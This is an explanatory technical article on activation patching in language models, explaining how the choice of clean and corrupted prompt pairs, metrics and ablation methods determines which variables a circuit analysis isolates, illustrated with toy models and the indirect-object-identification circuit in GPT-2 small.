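# How clean and corrupted prompt pairs determine which variable an activation-patching circuit explains

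## What is activation patching, and what is a circuit?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and looks at how the output changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations a trained model carries out. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. Researchers mostly apply it to language models, often to look for a circuit, which is a small part of the model that accounts for one behaviour.

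### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Circuit research mostly describes them the way *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) does. Each token is first converted to a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. An MLP processes each position separately and cannot access the vectors at earlier positions.

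Heads and MLPs communicate through a running total, the residual stream. There is one such total at each token position. Every component reads from it and adds its own output to it, so by the end of the model the total is simply a sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m$$

At the last position, the model converts this sum into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The sum also makes experiments easier, because a researcher can replace one component's contribution with another.

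Much of the classic work on circuits uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use it because so many earlier results are about it. Papers write "head 9.6" for head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

### Two tasks

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduces indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". IO usually denotes the correct name, and S1 and S2 denote the first and second occurrences of the repeated name.

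In the year-span task from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Because many answers are right, the score is the total probability the model gives to years above the start year, minus the total it gives to all other years.

### Copying one activation across

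An activation is the value that part of the model computes for a given input, such as the output of one attention head at one position. Patching it requires two prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour under study. The corrupted prompt is a variant with one or more properties changed, and those properties make up the contrast.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works through an IOI example. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", which makes "John" the right answer. The procedure, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out, then takes three runs and a comparison:

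1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the one saved in step 1, and let the rest of the model carry on from there.
4. Compare the output with the output of step 2.

If the model now answers "Mary", the copied activation carried enough information to restore the clean answer. The researcher repeats the last two steps for every component of interest to map where patching has an effect. Nanda did this for the residual stream in GPT-2 small, at every layer and position. In the early layers, the effect is at S2, the only word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, it moves to the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

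### Measuring the effect

A patch seldom flips the answer outright, so researchers need a graded measure. The usual one is the logit difference, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. For the IOI example this is

$$LD = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Across 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference (LD) of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since the ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{LD}$.

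To compare patches, researchers usually rescale the result by the gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. All three terms use the clean prompt's right answer, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, specifies for its own version of the formula. In an invented example, the clean run gives +3, the corrupted run gives −3 (it favours "John") and the patched run gives +1.5, so the share restored is 4.5 out of 6, or 75%.

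Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to the alternatives for two reasons. First, anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, so a component that only predicts that some name comes next does not affect the measure. Second, the measure is close to linear in the residual stream, so a component's contribution counts for about the same whatever the other components are doing. Probabilities lack this property because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

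The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise either when the "Mary" logit goes up or when the "John" logit goes down. A patch that just damages the corrupted run will tend to lower the logit for "John", that run's top answer, and this looks like a partial recovery. It therefore helps to check the two logits separately.

### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into the corrupted run. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests often give different results.

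Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising the neuron restores the behaviour, because its saved activation already contains the result of the earlier clean computation. Denoising the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing, so an experimenter who only denoised would miss the head.

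Redundant components produce the reverse pattern. Suppose two heads can each copy "Mary" to the output on their own. If only one is noised, the other still copies the name, so neither looks necessary. Denoising either one restores the answer. Real models have this kind of redundancy (the IOI circuit includes backup heads that take over when the usual ones are disabled), so finding that noising a component has no effect does not prove that the component is unused.

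Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe noising as the current default for measuring how much a component matters. They also prove that noising and denoising estimate different causal quantities, so their scores for the same head are not interchangeable even when both experiments are free of error.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a component's output for everything downstream that reads from the residual stream. The result shows that the component matters to later computation, but not which connections carry its effect. Path patching changes the component's effect along chosen connections only. For example, Hanna and colleagues can replace what the layer 10 MLP of GPT-2 small contributes directly to the logits while the heads and MLP of layer 11 still receive its original output, so any change in the prediction comes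 from the direct connection.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching as a method with four runs. The first two record activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. The third uses the clean prompt and holds every attention head at its clean value, except the head under test, which gets its corrupted value. The input that reaches the receiving component in this run is recorded. The fourth is an ordinary run on the clean prompt, except that the recorded input is inserted at the receiver. MLPs are recomputed in the third run, so a "direct" path can pass through MLPs but not through other heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method to any set of paths from input to output.

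The extra work is useful when two arrangements look the same under ordinary patching. Head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads from A and boosts the signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output distinguishes the two cases.

### Circuits and faithfulness

The connections between components form a graph from the input tokens to the logits. Its nodes are typically heads and MLPs, and an edge joins two nodes when one reads what the other wrote. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for IOI contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. They found it by hand, working backwards from the logits with path patching. Automated methods now do much of this work. ACDC, a 2023 algorithm, goes through the edges and removes those that barely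 change the output when patched.

Some papers define "circuit" more strictly than others. Hanna and colleagues define it as a minimal subgraph that suffices for the task. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that researchers typically test only whether a circuit is sufficient, and don't claim to have found the smallest one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use an openly practical definition, in which a circuit is a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. They add that the outcome depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

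That last measurement is faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour survives when the researcher patches or ablates everything outside the circuit. (To ablate a component is to remove its information by overwriting its activation.) For IOI the common formula is the share of the logit difference recovered:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}}}{LD_{\text{full model}}} \times 100\%$$

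The IOI circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, which gives 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a negative percentage means the circuit prefers the wrong answer, and a percentage above 100% means it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided. Miller and colleagues found that dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher percentages for the same circuit.

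Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a formula with a different zero point. They subtract the score of the model with every component ablated, from the top and the bottom of the fraction:

$$f = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}} - LD_{\text{all ablated}}}{LD_{\text{full model}} - LD_{\text{all ablated}}}$$

The two formulas agree when the fully ablated model has no preference between the answers, but differ when it prefers the wrong one. Suppose the full model scores +3, the fully ablated model scores −3, and the circuit scores 0. The first formula gives 0% and the second gives 50%. A faithfulness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula the researchers used and what they put in place of the components they switched off.

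### What goes in place of an activation

The simplest replacement for an activation is zero. This method, zero ablation, needs no second prompt, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the activation's usual level, so removing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and got noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of prompts. The average keeps what is constant across the set and removes what varies, so the choice of set matters. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts, which are IOI-style sentences with three different names, so no name repeats.

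The remaining option is to use the activation from one other prompt, as in the patching procedure above. Researchers call this resample ablation when they use it to switch components off. Its advantage is that the component only takes values the model actually produces on some input. Researchers use the term "activation patching" loosely. Mueller and colleagues also apply it to zeros, means and added noise, while others reserve it for values copied from another prompt.

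These choices affect a circuit's score. In 2024, Miller and colleagues re-tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and found that faithfulness was systematically lower when they ablated whole components with activations from individual ABC prompts than when they used the mean activations over such prompts.

Copying activations from another prompt also requires the researcher to write that prompt, since neither the model nor the task supplies it. For the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink, one researcher might change the second "John" to "Mary", and another might put in three new names. Both changes remove the original reason for answering "Mary", but they leave different features of the sentence unchanged.

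## Why can patching find only what differs between the two prompts?

A language model that continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" uses the facts that the text is in English, concerns a particular landmark, and is about to state a location. Heimersheim and Nanda use this example to show that the second prompt determines which of these facts a patching experiment investigates. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark and recall where it is. Using the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the second prompt instead locates the components that register the language. It may miss the components that recall the location, because the model may use the same ones in both languages. If the prompts differ in whether they call for the Colosseum's city or its country, patching finds what determines which attribute the model recalls.

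Zeroing a component doesn't offer this choice, because the output suffers if the component matters for the language, the landmark, or anything else the model needs. Patching holds the shared properties fixed, so it misses components that respond only to those properties. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that respond differently to Merkel and Biden, but not components that register a political leader or prepare the model to name a country, since both prompts affect those in the same way. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, says the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task", a point it credits to Miller and colleagues.

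### Identical activations

The argument is short enough to write out. Let $h(x)$ be a component's activation on prompt $x$, and let $f(x, v)$ be the model's output when it runs on $x$ with that activation overwritten by $v$. An ordinary run is then $f(x, h(x))$. With a clean prompt $c$ and a corrupted prompt $r$, the two patching effects are

$$\text{noising} = f(c, h(c)) - f(c, h(r))$$

$$\text{denoising} = f(r, h(c)) - f(r, h(r))$$

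If $h(c) = h(r)$, the two terms in each line are equal and both effects are exactly zero. A component that depends only on properties the prompts share has the same activation in both runs, so patching cannot detect it. Its patching score would be zero even if deleting it destroyed the behaviour completely. The same applies to groups of components and single paths, because overwriting any number of activations with identical copies changes nothing.

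In GPT-style models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so all activations before the first changed token are identical in the two runs. In Nanda's pair of "John gave the bag to" and "Mary gave the bag to", the first difference is S2, so patching any earlier position has no effect. Those positions include the first "John" and the first "Mary", which the model needs to do the task.

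In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) use the same fact to save computation. They study three vision-language models, which take an image along with text, and ask each model whether a question is safe given the image. One pair of questions is "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?", both about a picture of a railing at the edge of a drop. For patching, they keep only pairs that differ in exactly one token and skip every position before that token.

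Other pairs keep the text the same and change the image. The activations at the word positions can still differ, because those positions attend to different images. Comparing the two texts is therefore not enough to tell which activations match.

After the changed token, most activations differ at least slightly between the two prompts, since one vector can carry many properties at once. Patching still detects only the parts of the vector that differ. A component adds its output to the residual stream, so patching it changes the stream by $h(r) - h(c)$, and anything the two vectors have in common cancels. Suppose one head carries both the language of the text and the identity of the landmark, as separate parts that add together. A patch from the Louvre prompt then changes the landmark part and leaves the language part alone, so the results include the head's role in carrying the landmark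 but not its role in carrying the language.

### Differences that have no effect

The converse is false, because an activation can differ between the two runs without the output depending on the difference. In the notation above, this happens when $h(c) \neq h(r)$ but $f(c, h(c)) = f(c, h(r))$.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) found that a model held information in many places where it didn't use it. The model was based on the language model BERT and trained to judge how one sentence relates logically to another, for instance whether the first entails the second. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations, could recover the relation between the two sentences' object phrases from nearly every location the researchers tried. But when the researchers swapped activations between inputs, only a few locations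 changed the answer as they would if the model used that relation there.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues report something similar in much newer models. A linear readout of the last token's activation can sometimes predict the model's safety verdict at earlier layers than those where patching that activation changes the verdict. They add that a weak effect at one position does not rule out information spread over several positions. A patching effect of zero can therefore mean that the activations were the same, that they differed but the model did not use the difference, or that other components made up for the change.

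A positive result supports a firmer conclusion, that the component's activation differs between the prompts and the output depends on that difference. But if the prompts differ in several variables, it does not identify which one the component carries. Even replacing a single word, "Colosseum" with "Louvre", changes the landmark, the city, the country and the kind of building. An early component that detects museums and a late one that passes on the word "Paris" could both get high patching scores.

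Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate the same problem with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird has learned to peck at any red target, and it pecks at a crimson one. Saying that the crimson caused the pecking suggests that the particular shade mattered, but the bird would have pecked at a scarlet target too. An experimenter who only swapped the crimson target for a blue one would see the pecking stop but could not tell whether the shade or the redness was responsible.

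A contrast with several changes can still be informative if each variable would push the output somewhere different. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of how models look up which items in a text belong together, builds its prompt pairs this way. An invented example shows the idea. The original prompt reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie, Tim loves tea, Sue loves ham" and asks what Sue loves. The counterfactual prompt reads "Ann loves jam, Pete loves tea, Tim loves pie, Sue loves ham" and asks what Pete loves. The experimenter copies an activation from the second run into the first and looks at the answer:

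| Answer after the patch | What the activation carried |
|---|---|
| ham | nothing that changes the answer |
| pie | the position of the pair in question (second) |
| jam | the name in question (Pete) |
| tea | a pointer to the item itself, or the finished answer |

The last row can be read as either a pointer to the right item or the model's prediction of the next word. The paper acknowledges that its dataset cannot distinguish the two, because they change together in every pair.

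### A toy model with two variables

A small model with numbers shows how much the contrast can change the scores. Let $A$ stand for which name is repeated, with $A = 1$ for John and $A = -1$ for Mary. Let $P$ be 1 if the sentence has reached a point where a name is due, and 0 otherwise. One component carries $A$, another carries $P$, and the output is

$$Y = 3AP$$

$Y$ represents the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The product suits this task because which name is repeated should matter only when the next word should be a name. The clean prompt has $A = 1$ and $P = 1$, so $Y = 3$.

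The table gives results for three corrupted prompts. A noising score is how far the output falls from its clean value when one component takes its corrupted value. A denoising score is how far the output rises from its corrupted value when one component takes its clean value.

| What the contrast changes | Corrupted output | Noising A | Noising P | Denoising A | Denoising P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
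| A only (A = −1, P = 1) | −3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| P only (A = 1, P = 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both (A = −1, P = 0) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

When only $A$ changes, the component that carries $P$ scores zero in both directions. A researcher using only this contrast would leave it out of the circuit, even though setting its value to 0 would make the output 0. When only $P$ changes, the results reverse, and the component that carries $A$ is left out. Both experiments are correct, but they return different components because they isolate different variables in the same model.

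When the contrast changes both variables, noising finds both components, but their scores are hard to interpret. Noising $A$ lowers the output by 6 and noising $P$ lowers it by 3, yet noising both together lowers it by only 3. When a name is due, flipping $A$ takes the output from 3 to −3. Once $P$ is 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of $A$, so changing $A$ as well has no further effect. The separate scores add up to 9, three times the difference between the prompts, so they cannot be shares of it. They show that both components matter, but not which variable each one carries.

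Denoising with the same contrast is worse. Restoring $A$ alone does nothing, because the model isn't predicting a name. Restoring $P$ alone moves the output from 0 to −3, further from the clean answer, because the model now predicts a name but still has the wrong one marked as repeated. Someone who only denoised each component separately would conclude that $A$ is irrelevant and $P$ is harmful, although restoring both recovers the full 3. For each component, the noising and denoising scores differ by 6, a gap that Vaidvanathan and colleagues call an interaction effect.

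In the toy model, two prompts can also differ in a way that doesn't affect the output. If no name should come next in the sentence, so that $P = 0$, changing only $A$ flips the activation of the $A$ component from 1 to −1, but the output stays at 0.

### The metric is a second filter

A change in the model's output must also register in the number the researcher records. If $m$ is the metric, the noising score is really

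$$m\big(f(c, h(c))\big) - m\big(f(c, h(r))\big)$$

This is zero whenever the patch changes the output in a way that $m$ ignores.

The logit difference cancels anything that changes both names' logits equally, so it can hide a component completely. For example, we can add a third component to the toy model that responds to $P$ and, when a name is due, adds 5 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John". If the rest of the model contributes 1.5 and −1.5, the clean logits are 6.5 and 3.5. If we then corrupt the prompt so that no name is due and noise only this third component, its activation changes, so it passes the first test. The logits fall to 1.5 and −1.5, but their difference is still 3.

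Suppose that all the other words in the vocabulary together have as much weight as one word with a logit of 4. Patching the component then lowers the probability of "Mary" from about 88% to about 8%. A researcher who recorded the probability would call this one of the most important components in the model, but one who recorded the logit difference would not find it with any contrast.

Nanda treats this as an advantage in the IOI example, because the metric excludes the circuits that establish that a name should come next, even if the choice of prompts fails to exclude them. Whether excluding them is desirable depends on what the researcher wants to know.

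The metric therefore has to fit the contrast. For the Colosseum and the Louvre, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking at the logits of "Rome" and "Paris", the right answers to the two prompts. These logits would work badly for the contrast between "city" and "country", where the answer should change from "Rome" to "Italy" and "Paris" is wrong both times. A component that shifted the model from cities towards countries might lower the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" by the same amount, leaving the difference between them unchanged.

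### Averages over many prompts

The same reasoning applies to mean ablation, which uses a set of prompts instead of a single corrupted prompt, because the average keeps only what is constant across the set. Wang and colleagues give the example of a head that outputs a name. Averaging over sentences with different names removes the information about which name the head outputs but keeps the fact that it outputs a name.

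Suppose the toy model is run on a set of sentences in which a name is always due and the repeated name is John half the time and Mary half the time. The mean of $A$ is then 0 and the mean of $P$ is 1. Replacing the $A$ component's activation with its mean takes the output from 3 to 0, while doing the same to the $P$ component changes nothing. If a name is due in only half of the sentences, the mean of $P$ is 0.5, and replacing the $P$ component's activation with its mean takes the output from 3 to 1.5. The $P$ component now matters because the set has changed, even though the model and the clean prompt are the same.

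This is why Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts, in which all three names are different, rather than over IOI sentences. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over them would have kept the signal that some name is repeated, which helps with the task. The ABC average likewise keeps what ABC prompts have in common, including the fact that no name repeats. So to the extent that the ablated components represent repetition, they hold the value for a sentence with no repeated name.

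Wang and colleagues also wanted to preserve grammatical information. Their sentences come from 15 templates, and the word at a given position may be a verb in one template and a noun in another. Averaging over all the templates would have blurred the grammar along with the names, so they averaged within each template, which kept the grammatical information constant.

### Setting a variable to its value on another input

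So far the variables have been informal descriptions of what two prompts do or don't share. In causal abstraction, a theory Geiger and co-authors developed in the 2021 and 2023 papers, they are part of an explicit hypothesis. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, matches each variable in the algorithm to a location in the network, and checks whether intervening on the variable has the same result as intervening on its location.

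Geiger and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that the network first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. On the input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm returns 6. On (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9. If we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but set $S$ to 9, its value on the other input, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12.

The corresponding experiment on the network is an activation patch. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at the location thought to hold $S$ with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the network also returns 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. If the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs, the location carries $x + y$ and the network uses it as the algorithm does. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of patch an interchange intervention, where the base is the input the network runs on and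 the source is the input that supplies the activation. The clean prompt is the base in noising and the source in denoising.

The algorithm has an advantage over a plain search for large effects because it predicts a particular output. The patch must produce that output, not just change the answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition to locate circuits and variables in language models, applies this standard in one of its two tracks. A variable counts as a faithful summary of a component's role when intervening on the variable has the same effect as intervening on the component.

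The identity argument also applies when the two inputs differ but share the value of the variable being tested. With (1, 2, 3) as the base again and (2, 1, 9) as the source, $x + y$ is 3 on both, so the algorithm predicts that the output stays at 6. A location that holds $x + y$ passes this test, but so does one that has no influence on the output. The pair can rule out a location that holds $z$, since patching it would make the network return 12, but it provides no evidence that any location holds $x + y$. The 2021 paper therefore gives special attention to "impactful" pairs, in which the intervention changes the algorithm's output.

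In the extreme case, the base and source are the same input. The 2023 paper defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree, and notes that this reduces to ordinary task accuracy if every source is identical to its base. A network that gets the right answers by an entirely different method would then score just as well.

Nanda points out that even a well-chosen pair, such as "John gave the bag to" and "Mary gave the bag to" in the IOI example, lets patching track how information about the second subject moves through the network, but "not what computation is done with that information". Patching has an effect at S2 in the early layers and at the last position after layers 7 and 8. According to Wang and colleagues, heads at S2 detect that the name has occurred before, other heads carry this result to the last position,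 and later heads copy the remaining name. Nanda describes an alternative that would fit this evidence equally well. A head in layers 7 or 8 could carry the name "John" itself to the last position, and later components could copy every earlier name except that one. The network would then check for repetition at the last position rather than at S2.

The pair cannot separate these accounts because the name at S2 and the name that is repeated always change together. Separating them requires a source prompt in which no name repeats, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, John gave the bag to". We can patch the activation from this prompt at the last position, after layer 8, into a run on the prompt where Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". If the activation carries the name itself, the patched model should answer "Mary" instead of "John". If it carries a signal about repetition,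 that signal will be absent from the source, and the model should have little preference between the two names.

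## What does each way of corrupting an indirect-object sentence isolate?

In GPT-2 small, the last position of an IOI sentence receives information about which name is repeated and where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues found that the name's first position influences the answer more than its identity does. Changing a single word usually changes both, so separating them requires corrupted prompts designed around how the circuit works.

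### The circuit in GPT-2 small

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to that point. It attends most strongly where the query and the key match, and copies information from there. The 26 heads in the IOI circuit fall into seven types:

| Type | Heads | Where they act | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after S1 | which name came just before |
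| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | where S1 is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | where S1 is, found through the word after it |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last word | a signal to avoid the repeated name |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last word | the name they attend to |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last word | the same, with the opposite sign |
| Backup name-mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | last word | the answer, if the name movers are off |

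In the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the previous-token heads record at "and" that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John" (S2), the duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". The induction heads attend to "and", because the record there matches the current word. Both types then write the location of the first "John" into the residual stream at S2. Induction heads usually help a model continue a phrase it has seen before, but in this circuit they pass on this location instead.

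At the last word, the S-inhibition heads attend mainly to S2 and pass information from it into the queries of the name movers, which makes the name movers attend less to the first "John". The name movers instead attend to "Mary", with an average probability of 0.59, and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues checked that these heads copy names in general by simulating full attention to one name at a time. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

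Knocking out all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads take over. The negative name movers reduce the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Nearly all of this used ABC prompts as the reference. In the path-patching experiments, each IOI sentence had an ABC partner, which supplied the corrupted activations. The circuit's 87% faithfulness also depends on ABC prompts, since averages over them replaced the output of every head outside the circuit. That figure measures how well the circuit reproduces the preference for "Mary" over "John" when the other heads carry only information typical of a sentence with no repeated name. It covers only attention heads, because the MLPs stayed in place, although the model cannot do the task without the ones after the first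 layer.

### Five variables

At least five properties of the sentence could affect the output:

- the names themselves (John and Mary, as opposed to Alice and Bob)
- the position of the answer, which is either the first or the second of the two opening names
- which name is repeated
- whether any name is repeated
- whether a name is due at all

These overlap. With only two names in the sentence, the answer is whichever one is not repeated, so changing the repeated name also changes the answer. The position depends on the repeated name and on the order of the opening names. Let $n$ be 1 if the repeated name is John and −1 if it is Mary. Let $o$ be 1 if John comes first in the opening pair and −1 if Mary does. Then

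$$p = n \times o$$

is 1 when the repeated name comes first, which puts the answer second, and −1 when the repeated name comes second, which puts the answer first. A researcher cannot edit $p$ directly. The words of the prompt set $n$ and $o$, and $p$ follows from them.

There are four combinations:

| Prompt | $n$ | $o$ | $p$ | Answer | Place of answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
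| John and Mary … John (clean) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Mary | second | nothing |
| John and Mary … Mary | −1 | 1 | −1 | John | first | name and position |
| Mary and John … John | 1 | −1 | −1 | Mary | first | position only |
| Mary and John … Mary | −1 | −1 | 1 | John | second | name only |

The number of changed words does not reliably indicate how many variables changed. Changing only S2 alters one word but both variables. Isolating the position requires changing two words, and isolating the name requires changing the name in all three places.

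### Which heads should respond

If the circuit works as described, we can predict what happens when we noise one type of head at a time, by copying its output from a corrupted prompt into the clean run:

| Heads | S2 changed (name and position) | Opening names swapped (position only) | Both edits (name only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | none | some effect | the same effect |
| Duplicate-token and induction | large effect | large effect | little effect |
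| S-inhibition | largest effect | large effect | smaller effect |
| Name-mover | large effect | little effect | large effect |

When only S2 changes, patching the previous-token heads at the words where the circuit uses them has exactly zero effect, because those words come before S2 and the activations there are the same in both prompts. Someone who used only this contrast would leave these heads out of the circuit, even though the induction heads depend on them.

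The other two entries for the previous-token heads must be equal. "Mary and John … John" and "Mary and John … Mary" are the same prompt up to S2, so both supply the same vectors for the opening clause. The patched vectors record "Mary" as the token before "and", and "John" as the token before "went". When the clean run reaches its second "John", the induction heads should therefore attend to "went" and point to the wrong position. This happens even with the name-only contrast, where the position of the answer is the same in both prompts. The patch changes the order $o$, which the previous-token heads carry, but the clean run still supplies the original $n$, so $p$ is reversed. A computed variable can therefore change in the patched run even when it is the same in both prompts.

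Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching from sentences with an altered position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place caused less than 8% of that drop. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes the duplicate-token heads as passing on both the position and the identity of the name, but these results suggest that the identity they pass on matters little. The S-inhibition heads may get the name's identity directly from S2, where the name is the current word.

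The name movers should show the opposite pattern. When only the position changes, they copy "Mary" in both runs, so exchanging their outputs should make little difference. A search using only this contrast could miss the heads that write the answer. When only the name changes, they attend to the second place in both runs but copy "John" in one and "Mary" in the other.

### Two prompts with the same answer

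The model predicts "Mary" for both "John and Mary … John" and "Mary and John … John", but patching activations between them can make it predict "John".

In the corrupted run, the repeated name is in second place, so the S-inhibition heads carry a signal to avoid the second place. In the clean sentence, the second name is "Mary", which is the correct answer. If we copy the heads' output from the corrupted run into the clean run, the name movers attend to "John" instead of "Mary" and copy that name.

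Wang and colleagues tested this by patching all four S-inhibition heads together from sentences that reversed the position, the name or both. They summarised the results with a formula in which $p$ and $n$ are 1 when the patched heads carry the clean sentence's value and −1 when they carry the reverse:

$$LD \approx 2.31p + 0.99n$$

In 2025, Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own sentences for the benchmark MIB and obtained

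$$LD \approx 0.048 + 2.005p + 0.768n$$

The table compares the original measurements with what the two formulas give:

| Corrupted prompt | What the patch reverses | LD measured by Wang and colleagues | Their formula | Formula of Mueller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 3.55 | 3.30 | 2.82 |
| Mary and John … Mary | name | 1.77 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| Mary and John … John | position | −0.99 | −1.32 | −1.19 |
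| John and Mary … Mary | both | −3.16 | −3.30 | −2.73 |

Reversing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.54, enough for the model to prefer the wrong name on average. Reversing the name lowers it by 1.78, and the model still prefers the right name. The two reductions add up to 6.32, close to the 6.71 from reversing both, so the signals work almost independently at this point in the model. Position accounts for about 70% of the combined effect, so a researcher who changed only S2 and concluded that the S-inhibition heads carry the repeated name would have found the right heads but missed the position signal, which is responsible for most of their effect.

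The usual scale for patching results breaks down with the position-only contrast. The share restored divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences, and here the gap is close to zero because both runs favour "Mary" about equally. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, measure the fall relative to the clean run instead:

$$\text{fractional fall} = 1 - \frac{LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}}$$

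When the whole residual stream at the last word was patched after layer 8, between prompts that differed only in the order of the opening names, the average fall was 123.6% and the model chose the wrong name in 54.8% of cases. A fall above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name. Patching a single direction within that residual stream had a larger effect, with a fall of 140.7% and the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. This fits the account of the position signal, because a yes-or-no property such as "avoid the first place" needs only one direction.

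The same study shows that a search for directions can mislead even when the contrast between prompts is good. Patching all the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP did not disturb the answer and raised the logit difference by 8%. Yet Makelov and colleagues found a direction within those activations along which patching lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. One part of this direction differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers. The other part can affect later layers but hardly differs between the prompts.

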